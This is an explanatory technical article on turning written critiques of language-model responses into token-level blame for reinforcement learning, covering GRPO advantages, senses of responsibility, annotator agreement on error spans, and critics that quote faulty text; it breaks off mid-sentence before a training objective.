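# Turning a written critique into span-level blame within a model response

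## What it means to blame particular words for a fault

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (usually a word or part of a word), picks one, and repeats. Its response is the text it writes in answer to a question. A span is any continuous stretch of that response, from a single token to several sentences. A critique is a free-text statement of what is wrong, or right, with a response, written by a person or by another model that developers use to check responses. Span-level blame assigns responsibility for a fault described in a critique to particular spans.

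A small example shows why that step takes work. Someone asks a model, "A train leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes, and the walk takes 20. Can I make a 16:00 meeting?" The model responds, "95 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes, so the train arrives at 15:35. After the walk you are there at 15:55, in time." A critic, who may be a person or another model, writes, "The conversion is wrong, the conclusion is therefore wrong, and nothing is said about delays." The critic is right. Ninety-five minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so the train arrives at 15:45 and the walk ends at 16:05, five minutes late.

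Neither "conversion" nor "conclusion" occurs in the response. A human reader connects the critic's words to the model's words automatically, but a training procedure operates on tokens and needs the connection made explicit. This also helps readers, because a mark under "25" is quicker to check than a paragraph of criticism, and it saves more time in longer responses.

### One score for the whole response

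In training, the interest in span-level blame comes from how reinforcement learning ordinarily uses a score. The model samples several responses, called rollouts, to the same question. A checker gives each rollout a reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the training step turns these rewards into advantages. An advantage sets how strongly the step makes a token more or less likely. *DRACO* (2026), a paper on training agents, treats it as a multiplier on each token's update. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it unchanged.

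Two algorithms recur in this literature. The older is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, multiply each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and remove the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2, so that one update does not move the model too far. PPO usually needs a second trained model that predicts the reward to expect from each point in the text. (Confusingly, the field calls this second model a critic as well, though it writes no critiques.)

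*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the other algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which drops the second model and compares rollouts with one another instead. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The formula has an index for the rollout and none for the position within it. Every token of rollout i therefore gets the same A.

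Suppose the model answers the train question four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. Each token of the right response gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each token of the three wrong ones gets about −0.58. If the response above is among the wrong ones, "25" correctly gets −0.58, but so do "95 minutes", which the model copied correctly from the question, and "After the walk", which is harmless.

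*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this uniformity as a theorem and points out that it also affects successful rollouts. When one good step makes a rollout succeed, training reinforces the filler around that step just as much. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, still describe a single shared advantage as standard practice. They propose a finer unit, a chunk of 10,000 tokens, which suggests how long a rollout can be.

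When training uses several rewards at once, sharing each one across all the tokens can reinforce a mistake. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes a database query and only the selected column is wrong. The penalty for that column spreads over the whole query and the credit from the other rewards outweighs it, so the training method rewards the entire query, including the wrong column.

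Giving every token the same advantage does less harm than the examples suggest if rollouts are plentiful. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that GRPO recovers the same token-level credit in expectation, without ever observing it directly. In the train example, "After the walk" appears in both right and wrong responses, so the upward and downward pushes on it roughly cancel over many rollouts. "1 hour 25 minutes" appears mostly in wrong responses, so the pushes on it accumulate. The proof assumes large groups and leaves out PPO-style clipping. Under these conditions, the shared advantage is noisy but correct on average, and much of the benefit span-level blame can offer is learning the same thing from fewer rollouts.

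Averaging does not always help. If all four rollouts fail, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, stress that this happens on exactly the problems the model cannot yet solve. A critic can still describe what went wrong in each failed attempt.

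Averaging also cannot correct a reward that depends only on the final answer. A response that converted 95 minutes to 1 hour 45 minutes would have the traveller reach the meeting at 16:15, correctly conclude "too late", and receive full reward despite the false conversion. In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for such cases in mathematics solutions written by open models of the time. Among solutions with a correct final answer, a wrong step appeared in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest, Olympiad-level set.

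One answer is to score each reasoning step separately, which DeepSeekMath tried using a trained model. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores of all steps that end at or after it, so a bad late step still counts against the sound words before it. In *TEXT2GRAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from critiques instead, objecting that a single number doesn't show what was wrong or where. They give each token −1 if it lies in a criticised span, +1 if in a praised one, and 0 otherwise. If a critique faulted only "1 hour 25 minutes" in the train response, those words would get −1 and the rest 0.

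All of this presupposes that someone has already decided which words deserve the −1.

### Three things "responsible" can mean

The critic of the train response complained about the conversion and the conclusion. The plainest reading of "the words responsible" is the words the critic refers to, which here are "1 hour 25 minutes" and "in time". Where these spans begin and end is unclear. "The conversion" might mean all of "95 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes" or only "25", and "the conclusion" might include the arrival at 15:55. The remark about delays refers to no words in the response, because the fault is that they are missing.

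On this reading, the false times 15:35 and 15:55 get no blame, only because the critic did not mention them. Another equally correct critic might have listed all four mistakes or only the first.

In a different reading, only the words where the fault begins are to blame, which here are "1 hour 25 minutes" or, more narrowly, "25". The rest of the response is wrong only because it relies on that duration. A train that leaves at 14:10 and takes 1 hour 25 minutes does arrive at 15:35, a 20-minute walk from there does end at 15:55, and 15:55 is in time for 16:00.

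*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) turns this into a set of labels, using a judge model to sort each criticised step into one of four classes. A new error would be wrong even if everything before it were right. A propagated error is wrong only because it uses an earlier mistaken result. A restatement repeats a wrong result without fresh reasoning. The last class is for steps that are not errors. In the train response, "25" is a new error, and "15:35", "15:55" and "in time" are propagated errors. A closing line such as "So yes, you can make it" would be a restatement.

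The distinction matters in training because penalising "15:35" means penalising a correct addition. It also matters to annotators. Zheng and colleagues label only the earliest error in each solution because the correctness of later steps "may become ambiguous or debatable". In their example, a step computes x = 2 when x should be 3, and the algebra that follows is correct but uses the wrong value.

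Inheritance is also strong in practice, and a mistake already in the text tends to shape what follows even when a more capable model takes over. In the same study that supplies the four labels, the authors took 85 wrong solutions by a small model to problems that a stronger model could usually solve, cut them at successive points, and had the stronger model continue. Starting from scratch, the stronger model reached the right answer 82% of the time. Starting from the latest cut, it did so 29% of the time, and 35% of its continuations ended in the small model's wrong answer, up from 1%.

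Critics do not reliably distinguish reference from origin, even when instructed to. Maniparambil and colleagues told their critic, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to list a later step only if it introduced a new, independent error. In one of their logic puzzles, the solver wrongly classed an islander named Liam as a liar. The critic still listed as its third error a sentence that merely relied on this misclassification, explaining that it "propagates the earlier incorrect classification". The explanation is accurate, but a program that penalised every sentence the critic listed would penalise this one for an error made earlier.

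In the remaining sense, the words to blame are those that would have to change to make the response correct. Which words these are depends on whether the other words stay as written. If they do, correcting only "25" to "35" produces a response in which a journey of 1 hour 35 minutes from 14:10 ends at 15:35, and the traveller is still told that there is time, so all four wrong items have to change.

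| Words in the response | The critic refers to them | The fault begins there | They must change if the rest stays as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 hour 25 minutes" | yes | yes | yes |
| "15:35" | no | no | yes |
| "15:55" | no | no | yes |
| "in time" | yes | no | yes |

If only the verdict counts, however, replacing "in time" with "too late" is enough. The response would then contradict itself, since it would still have the traveller arriving at 15:55 for a 16:00 meeting.

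The result changes again if the model can rewrite everything after the repair. *HPFA* (2026), a method for finding the cause of a failed chain of reasoning, keeps everything before a chosen step, replaces that step, and lets the model sample all later steps again. The root cause is the earliest step for which some replacement recovers the right answer. If we replace "25" with "35", the model will most likely go on to write 15:45, 16:05 and "too late" without further correction, so the words that need repair are also the words where the fault began.

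An older theory helps show why the word "earliest" matters in that definition. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility of a cause as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. In an election won 11–0, five other votes must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter for the winner has a responsibility of 1/6.

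If we apply this measure to the train response as fixed text, with "the response contains a false statement" as the outcome, each of the four false statements has a responsibility of 1/4, because correcting it changes the outcome only after the other three have been corrected. We can also treat the response as a chain of calculation, in which every later statement follows from the one before, and take the false verdict as the outcome. Correcting any one of the conversion, the arrival time or the time at the end of the walk then reverses the verdict. Each has a responsibility of 1, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

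The counterfactual alone cannot break the tie, so HPFA simply stipulates that later repairable steps count as consequences of the first one. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which looks for the decisive mistake when several models work together, handles ties similarly. When several repairs seem able to rescue the task, it separates the step that introduces an error from later ones that "merely execute, propagate, or expose it".

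Which of the three senses is correct depends on the purpose. A trainer who wants the model to stop miscounting minutes should want the origin of the error. An editor who has to publish the response needs every word that must change, and the traveller mainly needs to know that "in time" is false. Problems arise when a method finds spans in one sense and its users interpret them in another.

### From critique to span

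There are three ways to assign a critique's blame to particular tokens in a response. The critic can quote the words it blames, and a program then finds them in the response. Alternatively, a model can compute the probability of each token in the existing response with and without the critique in context, and blame goes to the tokens that the critique makes less likely. Finally, a model can write a corrected version, and a program then marks the words that differ.

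The second route uses the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are. For probabilities p and q it is KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)), summed over all possible next tokens i, and it is zero only when the two agree. DeepSeekMath uses it as a penalty that keeps the model being trained close to a reference copy. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use it to compare a model's predictions before and after feedback is added to its context.

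## How far people agree on where a fault lies

The usual way to check a method's spans is to compare them with gold spans, the ones people have accepted as faulty. If two careful annotators mark different words in the same response, no method can score perfectly against both. So before judging a method, it helps to know how closely annotators agree with each other.

### Scoring two sets of marks

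Suppose Ruth and Tom each mark the faults in the train response: "95 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes, so the train arrives at 15:35. After the walk you are there at 15:55, in time." Ruth marks "1 hour 25 minutes" and "in time". Tom marks "25", "15:35" and "in time".

To score Tom, we take Ruth's marks as the answer key. Precision P is the share of Tom's marks that the key confirms. Recall R is the share of Ruth's marks that Tom found. F1 is their harmonic mean,

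$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

which is high only if both are high. With Tom's marks as the key, precision and recall would trade places and F1 would stay the same. That makes it a convenient measure of agreement between two people when neither is the authority.

The scoring rule determines which marks count as confirmed. Under exact matching, only "in time" counts. Token scoring compares the marked tokens, regardless of where spans begin and end. If each word or clock time is one token, Ruth marked six, Tom marked four, and they share three. Character scoring does the same with characters. Overlap scoring counts a span as found if it shares even one character with a span in the other set. We can also compare only which sentences contain a mark, and by that measure Ruth and Tom agree completely.

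| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| Characters | 9/14 | 9/24 | 0.47 |
| Tokens | 3/4 | 3/6 | 0.60 |
| Overlapping span | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.80 |
| Sentence | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 |

The same two people therefore agree at 0.40 or at 1.00, and a figure quoted without its rule means very little.

Ruth and Tom disagree about two things. Tom thinks "15:35" is a fault and Ruth does not, perhaps because it follows correctly from the wrong duration. They agree that the conversion contains a fault and differ only on its boundaries. If Tom widened "25" to "1 hour 25 minutes", token F1 would rise to 0.92 and overlap F1 would stay at 0.80. If he dropped "15:35" instead, overlap F1 would reach 1.00 and token F1 only 0.67. As a rough guide to published results, a low overlap score means that the annotators are marking different faults, and a high overlap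 score with a low exact-match score means that they are marking the same faults with different boundaries.

### Errors in translations

Much of the evidence comes from machine translation. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, expert raters mark each error span in a translation and give it a category, such as grammar or mistranslation, and a severity, major or minor. In a simpler scheme, Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark spans and severity but don't assign detailed categories. The annual WMT evaluation campaigns have used both.

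In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared independent rounds of human annotation from two campaigns. Agreement on the 2023 MQM data (two language pairs) was 0.51 by overlap F1 and 0.43 by character F1. On the 2025 ESA data (14 language pairs), the scores were 0.45 and 0.43. Since one shared character is enough for an overlap, roughly half the errors one annotator marked had no counterpart in the other's work. The character scores are only a little lower, which suggests that disagreement over boundaries is the smaller problem.

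Agreement also depends on the type of error. In the 2023 data it was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. When annotators also had to agree on the category, agreement was 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.19 for awkward phrasing and 0.07 for wording inappropriate to the context. They hardly agreed on which passages were free of errors (0.10). Almaghout and colleagues attribute this to length, because in a nearly perfect translation of several paragraphs, one annotator or the other will usually find a small imperfection to mark.

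In the 2025 data, agreement on the overall scores for translations into Egyptian Arabic exceeded 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Nearly all the other language pairs fell below 0.667, the customary minimum for even tentative conclusions. About 60% of the Egyptian Arabic translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the guidelines required annotators to give any text in the wrong variety a score of zero and a single error span. People agreed very well when the fault covered the whole text and the guidelines specified how to mark it.

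Trained raters seem to mark different errors mostly because they overlook some. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators finished annotations of news texts to correct, without telling them who had made the marks. When the marks were their own, the translators deleted about a tenth of them and added new errors amounting to 30% of the original number for Chinese–English and 41% for English–German. When the marks were a colleague's, they kept most of them, deleting between 21% and 25%, and added new errors amounting to more than half the original number.

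Raters accepted some of those marks out of deference. The researchers planted false errors on short stretches that none of the original annotators had marked, and on average raters left 13% of them untouched in one language pair and 25% in the other, though one rater left 79%. A second look still helped overall, raising character F1 between separate annotators from 0.31–0.35 to 0.36–0.39 once both sets of annotations had been revised.

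Those figures are lower than the 0.43 above, although both studies drew on the 2023 campaign. The scoring rule is probably part of the reason, because Riley and colleagues gave only half credit when both annotators marked a character but gave it different severities. They also used only the news texts.

*LQM* (2026), which proposes a more linguistic version of MQM, reports a quite different pattern on 377 translations with two annotators each. Overlap F1 was 0.82 and character F1 0.76, but exact-span F1 was only 0.44. The annotators largely found the same errors but marked different boundaries. When a match also required the same error type and severity, agreement fell to 0.39.

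### Errors in text that models write from data

The translators in these studies had a source text to compare with. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement on simpler material: short weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from tables of data. Seven annotators from the research team marked errors in the same 12 texts, using six categories the team had defined. Their average F1 was 0.44.

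This F1 gives each span partial credit equal to the fraction of its characters that the other annotator also marked. Precision and recall average these fractions over spans, so one long span cannot dominate. (Ruth and Tom would get 0.61.) F1 also requires the categories to match. It does not account for near misses that do not overlap, or for agreement by chance, so the team also calculated gamma, which finds the best alignment between two sets of spans and penalizes differences in position and category. Gamma was 0.40, where 1 is perfect. Neither measure gives credit when both annotators leave a text blank, so a separate score of 1/(1+n) covers texts that at least one annotator left blank, where n is the number of spans the other marked.

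The team then recruited crowdworkers, admitting only the 50 of 230 candidates who scored above 0.5 against the researchers' own annotations. The researchers later judged a sample of 108 spans from the crowdworkers who took part and found 49 fully correct and 31 wrong, with most of the rest assigned to the wrong category. The language models in the study did about as well as the crowdworkers. A method can therefore lose points for disagreeing with human annotations that are wrong, so anyone reporting such a score should say how the annotations were made and whether anyone checked them.

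Kasner and colleagues also warn that marking spans works poorly for some faults, such as omissions and overall style. In the 2025 translation data, agreement on missing content was 0.20.

### Larger units

One way to prevent disagreement about where a faulty span starts and ends is to fix the units in advance. Annotators of mathematical and scientific reasoning usually get a solution already divided into numbered steps and name the first wrong one. Because they stop there, they don't have to decide how to label later steps that inherit the error.

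People who agree that a response contains an error often disagree about where it is. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, ran a pilot in which six annotators independently checked 18 solutions by frontier models to very hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but they agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time, and to within one step 64% of the time. The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and abandons it. To resolve these cases, the researchers decided that a false claim counts as an error even in an abandoned attempt, but a sound attempt that leads nowhere does not.

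Zheng and colleagues, whose benchmark of mathematics solutions appeared in the previous section, also found that people agree more on whether a solution is faulty than on where the fault lies. Three annotators with doctoral-level training first reviewed each solution. They were unanimous on 80% to 96% of the solutions that turned out to be sound, depending on the difficulty of the problems, but on only 48% to 67% of the faulty ones. These figures overstate agreement, because the researchers discarded about 30% of all solutions when no three of five annotators gave the same answer. The annotators could see the reference answers throughout. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a similar benchmark for logical and scientific reasoning, showed annotators each other's conflicting labels and reasons but still lost about 15% of its cases.

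Selecting cases can push agreement much higher. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, two people checked a sample of solutions on which two language models had already agreed at every step. The two people agreed on the positions of errors more than 95% of the time. This figure is useful for auditing those labels, but it is a poor guide to how often people would agree on unfiltered cases.

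Fixed steps have drawbacks too. Ruth and Tom would both blame the step "95 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes" and would no longer disagree about "25", but a training procedure that penalised the whole step would also penalise the correct "95 minutes". Step boundaries are also somewhat arbitrary. Zheng and colleagues found that some models broke their solutions into very short pieces and others into long paragraphs, and had to use another model to divide them more evenly before people could label them consistently. The right unit is probably the smallest one on which annotators can still agree, and for reasoning that seems to be closer to a step than to a token.

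### From a reviewer's comment to the passage

All these annotators had to find the faults as well as place them. Someone who starts from a critique has an easier job, because they have already been told that something is wrong and roughly what it is. The closest human equivalent is an author or editor working through peer reviews.

*ARIES* (D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues, 2023) collected reviews of computer science papers and linked each request for a change to the edits that the authors made in response. Two annotators first marked the requests within the reviews. Of their spans, 88% overlapped, but the annotators included different amounts of context, so only 65% of the tokens that either marked were marked by both. This is a Jaccard index of 0.65, which corresponds to a token F1 of about 0.79.

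To measure agreement on the links, a second annotator checked 25 comments, and Cohen's kappa was 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both annotators had the authors' written replies, in which they often say where the change is. An expert who had only the comment and the text before and after revision found 77% of the correct edits, and 66% of the links the expert proposed were correct, for an F1 of 0.71. The test was small, and the 95% confidence interval for F1 was 0.55 to 0.81.

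The expert's F1 depended heavily on how the reviewer phrased the comment. On comments with at least one matching edit, it was 0.79 if the comment made clear what to do and 0.61 if it only implied a request, as in "Only one dataset was used". To act on that sentence, the reader has to know that reviewers consider one dataset too few, and then work out which paragraphs a second one would affect. If a comment quotes the paper or names a figure, the reader has to do little more than look it up.

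D'Arcy and colleagues also tried linking review comments to edits by wording alone. Their program looked for replies in which authors quoted a review comment, and then for edits that shared enough phrases with the reply. Of 50 links they checked, 46 were right. But the program recovered only 2% of the links that people had made by hand, because most of the time the wording does not match.

The comparison with span-level blame is imperfect. An edit shows where an author chose to repair the paper, so it marks the words that must change, which may not be the words where the fault began. The edits also cover whole paragraphs, so the 0.71 doesn't measure disagreement about boundaries within a paragraph.

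Checking a link that someone else has proposed is easier still. For *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, annotators judged whether language models had correctly identified an error and disagreed in only 32 of 285 cases. In *ProReviewer* (2026), two experts checked whether points in machine-written reviews rested on the evidence cited for them, and agreed 95% of the time. Their kappa was lower, at 0.66, because almost all the links were good and two people who approved nearly everything would often agree by chance. Raters also tolerated planted errors in translations, which is another reason not to treat approving a span someone else has marked as equal to finding it independently.

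### What score a method could reach

A method can score higher against human annotators than they score against each other. Suppose each annotator notices any given fault with probability 0.51, independently of the others, and never marks anything correct as a fault. Two such annotators would have an overlap F1 of about 0.51, as in the 2023 translation data. A flawless method would have a recall of 1 against either annotator but a precision of only 0.51, because every fault the annotator missed would count as a false positive. Its F1 would be about 0.68. Real annotators also mark things that their colleagues reject, so its actual F1 is likely to be somewhat lower.

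A method that finds faults without a critique and is scored against one person's marks is therefore doing well at an overlap F1 between 0.5 and 0.7. A method that starts from a critique should do better, because the critique removes most of the disagreement about whether there is a fault. Judging by the expert in ARIES, a reasonable target is about 0.7 overall, nearer 0.8 for explicit critiques and 0.6 for oblique ones, provided that the scoring is lenient about boundaries. Under exact matching, an F1 of 0.44 matches the annotators in *LQM*. These figures are estimates from related tasks, and scoring against marks that several people had agreed on would allow higher scores. A reported F1 of 0.95 on freely marked spans would be a reason to check closely how the researchers chose their cases.

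## Making the critic quote the words it blames

The most direct way to connect a critique to particular words is to have the critic quote them. A program can then find them in the response.

Early versions of this idea included little critique. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic* (first titled "Beyond Sparse Rewards"), had a language model list the phrases that contributed to a text's overall score. In their example, a one-sentence film review scores −2 for sentiment. The critic lists "breathtaking visuals" as positive and "story falls flat" as negative. Each token in the first phrase gets +1, each token in the second gets −1, and the −2 goes on the last token of the text. In the experiments, the phrase rewards had between a tenth and half the weight of the overall score.

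To test whether extra rewards of any kind would help, Cao and colleagues also gave rewards to randomly chosen tokens, at the same rate as the critic did. On a task of making text less toxic, the random rewards brought no improvement over the overall score alone, so the critic's benefit came from which words it chose. The critic stayed fixed during training, which the researchers list as a weakness because a model's mistakes become harder for the same critic to judge as the model improves.

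The critic was told to mark the shortest phrase possible. One example in the prompt is a sentence that dismisses women who study physics, and the marked words include "just not cut out for it". Nothing in that phrase is offensive by itself, so anyone who read only the quote would need an explanation. Training can still use the mark, because each update changes a token's probability given the text before it.

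### Asking for a quote and a reason

Maniparambil and colleagues give their critic the problem, a notice that the final answer is wrong, the solution with every sentence numbered, and a correct reference solution, in that order. For each error, the critic must write one line containing an exact quote of at most ten words and one short sentence on what is wrong there. It must put the earliest error first and keep the whole critique to at most five errors and 120 words. If it cannot tell where the reasoning first goes wrong, it should list each plausible place.

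For the train response, "95 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes, so the train arrives at 15:35. After the walk you are there at 15:55, in time", a good critique in this format has a single line:

> ERROR 1: "1 hour 25 minutes" – 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes.

The critic should stop after one quote, because the instructions exclude later steps that only inherit a mistake. Without that rule, "in time" would be a reasonable second quote. The wording of the prompt therefore determines whether the critic blames only the origin of a fault or everything it dislikes. The complaint that the response ignores delays doesn't fit the format, because the response has no words about delays to quote.

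The reference solution comes after the student's solution so that the critic is less likely to quote the reference by mistake. For mathematics problems, the dataset's reference solutions were long, unedited chains of thought, which weaker critics mistook for a second student's attempt. The researchers gave those critics clean derivations instead. For code, Wang and colleagues show the critic whether the program passed its tests and, if it failed, the failing test and the error output.

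The prompt is less well designed in one respect, because two of its instructions conflict. The critic should list several candidate locations rather than miss the true one, but it should also report only errors it is certain about. Different critics may well resolve this differently.

Quotes show the model where the error is, but without a reason it often has little information about what to change. Maniparambil and colleagues placed critiques in a model's context and measured how its token probabilities changed just after the first error. Removing the quotes made the change less concentrated there. Removing the reasons left the change mostly in the same place, but on logic puzzles the drop in the probability of the wrong text shrank from 0.62 to 0.16 on their standardised scale.

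### From the quote to the tokens

Once the critic has quoted "1 hour 25 minutes", a program searches the response for that string. Counting characters from 0, the quote starts at position 14 and ends just before position 31. The program then has to find the tokens that cover this interval. Many tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, attach the space before a word to the word itself. With such a tokenizer the relevant stretch might look like this:

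| Token | Characters (end not included) | Relation to the quote | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| " is" | 10–13 | outside | 0 |
| " 1" | 13–15 | partly inside | −1 |
| " hour" | 15–20 | inside | −1 |
| " 25" | 20–23 | inside | −1 |
| " minutes" | 23–31 | inside | −1 |
| "," | 31–32 | outside | 0 |

The token " 1" begins one character before the quote, so the program needs a rule for partial overlaps. If it accepted only tokens that lie wholly inside the quote, it would lose " 1", which hardly matters here. But if the critic had quoted only "25", at positions 21 to 23, no token would qualify, and the fault would get no label even though the critic had located it exactly. Accepting any overlap avoids this, but it sometimes includes a character or two that the critic did not blame.

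Character positions are necessary because the critic and the trained model usually tokenize text differently. Wang and colleagues take quotes from OpenAI's GPT-4o, find their character positions, and then apply the tokenizer of the Llama model they are training. Where the boundaries do not line up, they leave the affected text at 0, which is safe for long quotes but riskier for very short ones.

Such mismatches will be common in some kinds of text. Štulc and Drchal (2026) report in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* that 22% of the error spans in a set of human-annotated translations begin or end inside a word, typically at a wrong grammatical ending. A tokenizer may not split the word at that point, and training cannot penalise only part of a token.

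### When the quote is not in the response

All of this assumes that the search succeeds. Strong critics nearly always quote correctly, and weak ones often do not.

| Critic | What it quoted | Quotes found verbatim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Wang and colleagues) | code, summaries, answers to open questions | 97.5–99.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (Maniparambil and colleagues) | reasoning by Qwen3-1.7B | 95–98% |
| Qwen3-8B (same study) | reasoning by Qwen3-1.7B | 82–96% |
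| Qwen3-1.7B (same study) | its own reasoning | 64–77% |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think (same study) | its own reasoning | 80–87% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (same study) | its own reasoning | 58–74% |

Wang and colleagues could not find 0.93% of GPT-4o's quotes from code, 1.30% from summaries and 2.47% from answers to open questions. The ranges in the other rows cover logic puzzles and two levels of mathematics problems. The two studies used different texts and prompts, so small differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 mean little. The gap between large and small critics is probably far too big to be explained by the set-up.

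Small critics also break the required format. The figures for models that criticise their own work rely on a lenient parser, which accepts some departures from the template. With a strict parser, Qwen3-1.7B's match rate falls from 64–77% to 33–45%. Improving the parser is therefore worthwhile before concluding that a small critic cannot quote.

Critics sometimes quote the wrong document. When asked about a solution to a calculus problem, Qwen3-1.7B quoted the line of its own prompt stating that the student's answer was wrong. Searching the response for the exact quote catches this mistake. On a logic puzzle, the same model listed five statements from the solver's final answer as errors, then said each one was correct. These quotes pass the search, so a program that looked only at quotes would penalise all five statements, but one that also read the reasons could discard the critique.

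Another cause is that language models tend to tidy up text as they copy it. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) describes models that fix typos, change capitalization and even correct false statements. In one example, the model copied "Saint - Gaudens" as "Saint-Gaudens", which an exact search of the input cannot find.

This habit is especially awkward in a critic, which has to copy text it has judged to be wrong. A critic of the train response might misquote the arrival time, 15:35, as 15:45, the correct time. Approximate matching, which accepts the most similar string in the response, can't resolve this misquote, because 15:45 differs by one digit from both 15:35 and 15:55, the end of the walk.

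A cautious program would search for the exact quote first, then search again ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation, and accept an approximate match only if it is close and no other passage matches as well. It would drop any quote it still couldn't match or ask the critic again. Wang and colleagues do something similar when they prepare their training data, filtering out bad quotes or having them annotated again. The method of repair hardly matters with GPT-4o as the critic, because so few quotes need it, but with a critic that misquotes a third of the time, it determines how much of the critique can be used.

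A quote can also match more than one place in the response. The solver in one of Maniparambil's puzzles wrote "Liam is a knave" in both its reasoning and its final answer, so a critic that quotes only those four words could mean either place. The critic can resolve this by stating which occurrence it means. Semin and colleagues tested this on an artificial task full of repeated phrases, and scores rose by roughly 30 to 50 percentage points. On ordinary tasks, where most phrases occur once, it had no clear benefit. In a long response, a longer quote or a sentence number is probably better, because language models are poor at counting.

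Semin and colleagues also asked models for character positions instead of quotes, but the models often returned positions that cut through words or lay outside the text. Inserting position numbers into the text helped considerably in some cases, though it still did worse than quoting on most tasks.

### Preventing misquotation

If the critic runs on the researcher's own computers, software can prevent false quotes instead of repairing them. Before the critic picks each token of a quote, the software can rule out any token that would make the quote differ from the response's text.

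In LogitMatch, a method used by Semin and colleagues, the critic writes freely until it opens a quote. Inside the quote, it can only pick tokens that continue a passage of the response, or close the quote. If the response contains "1 hour 25" but not "1 hour 35", a critic that has quoted "1 hour" can continue with "25" but not "35". Every quote is therefore an exact substring of the response, but if the phrase is repeated, the critic must still say which occurrence it means.

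Štulc and Drchal's method also identifies each span's position. The model reproduces the entire text and inserts tags where each span begins and ends, while the software blocks any token that would alter the text. Without this restriction, 34.6% of outputs failed to reproduce the input, compared with 56 out of 255,312 with it, usually because the model ran out of space or never finished reasoning. They also had models return each span with a short piece of copied context, which is close to what a quoting critic does. That method lost 8.5% of its spans because the context did not occur in the text, and 22.4% on longer legal passages.

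Perfect copying does not guarantee better judgement. On four of the six datasets, the models that returned copied context were more accurate overall than those that inserted tags, despite the spans they lost. Models seem to mark too much when they go through every word of the text. Tagging also uses many more tokens than necessary when faults are rare. On the legal passages it took 3.6 times as many tokens as listing spans when the model did not reason first, and a response to a hard mathematics problem can run to hundreds of sentences. Neither restriction works through a commercial service that returns only finished text. For a strong critic that misquotes one time in fifty, an ordinary search is good enough.

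### Training a smaller model to write the quotes

Calling a large commercial model for every response during training is slow and costly. Wang and colleagues use GPT-4o only to produce examples and then train a smaller model to imitate it.

GPT-4o reasons step by step about a response, then writes a one-paragraph critique and lists "good spans" and "poor spans" in a fixed format that a program can read. For summaries, it may list at most two of each. Each span must be a phrase from the response, and the critique must support it. Annotating all three of the paper's datasets cost about $73, less than half a cent per response.

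A program uses these lists to label each token +1 if it is in a good span, −1 if it is in a poor one and 0 otherwise. For the train response, GPT-4o might list "1 hour 25 minutes" and "in time" as poor and "After the walk" as good, because the response includes the walk. With the tokenizer assumed above, six tokens would get −1, three would get +1, and the rest, including those in the false times 15:35 and 15:55, would get 0.

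The requirement that a critique support its spans still lets the critic blame phrases that contain no error. In one of the paper's examples, the critique faults a summary for leaving out a writer's fear of rejection. The poor spans are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", neither of which is false. GPT-4o may have listed them because its instructions allow it to blame phrases that take up room better used for something else. A −1 on "first time author" makes that phrase less likely but does not indicate what the model should write instead.

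The smaller model is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its training examples consist of a prompt x, a response y, and a target text z = [c; A(y)], which is the critique c followed by the list of labelled spans A(y). The model, with parameters φ, learns to write z by minimising

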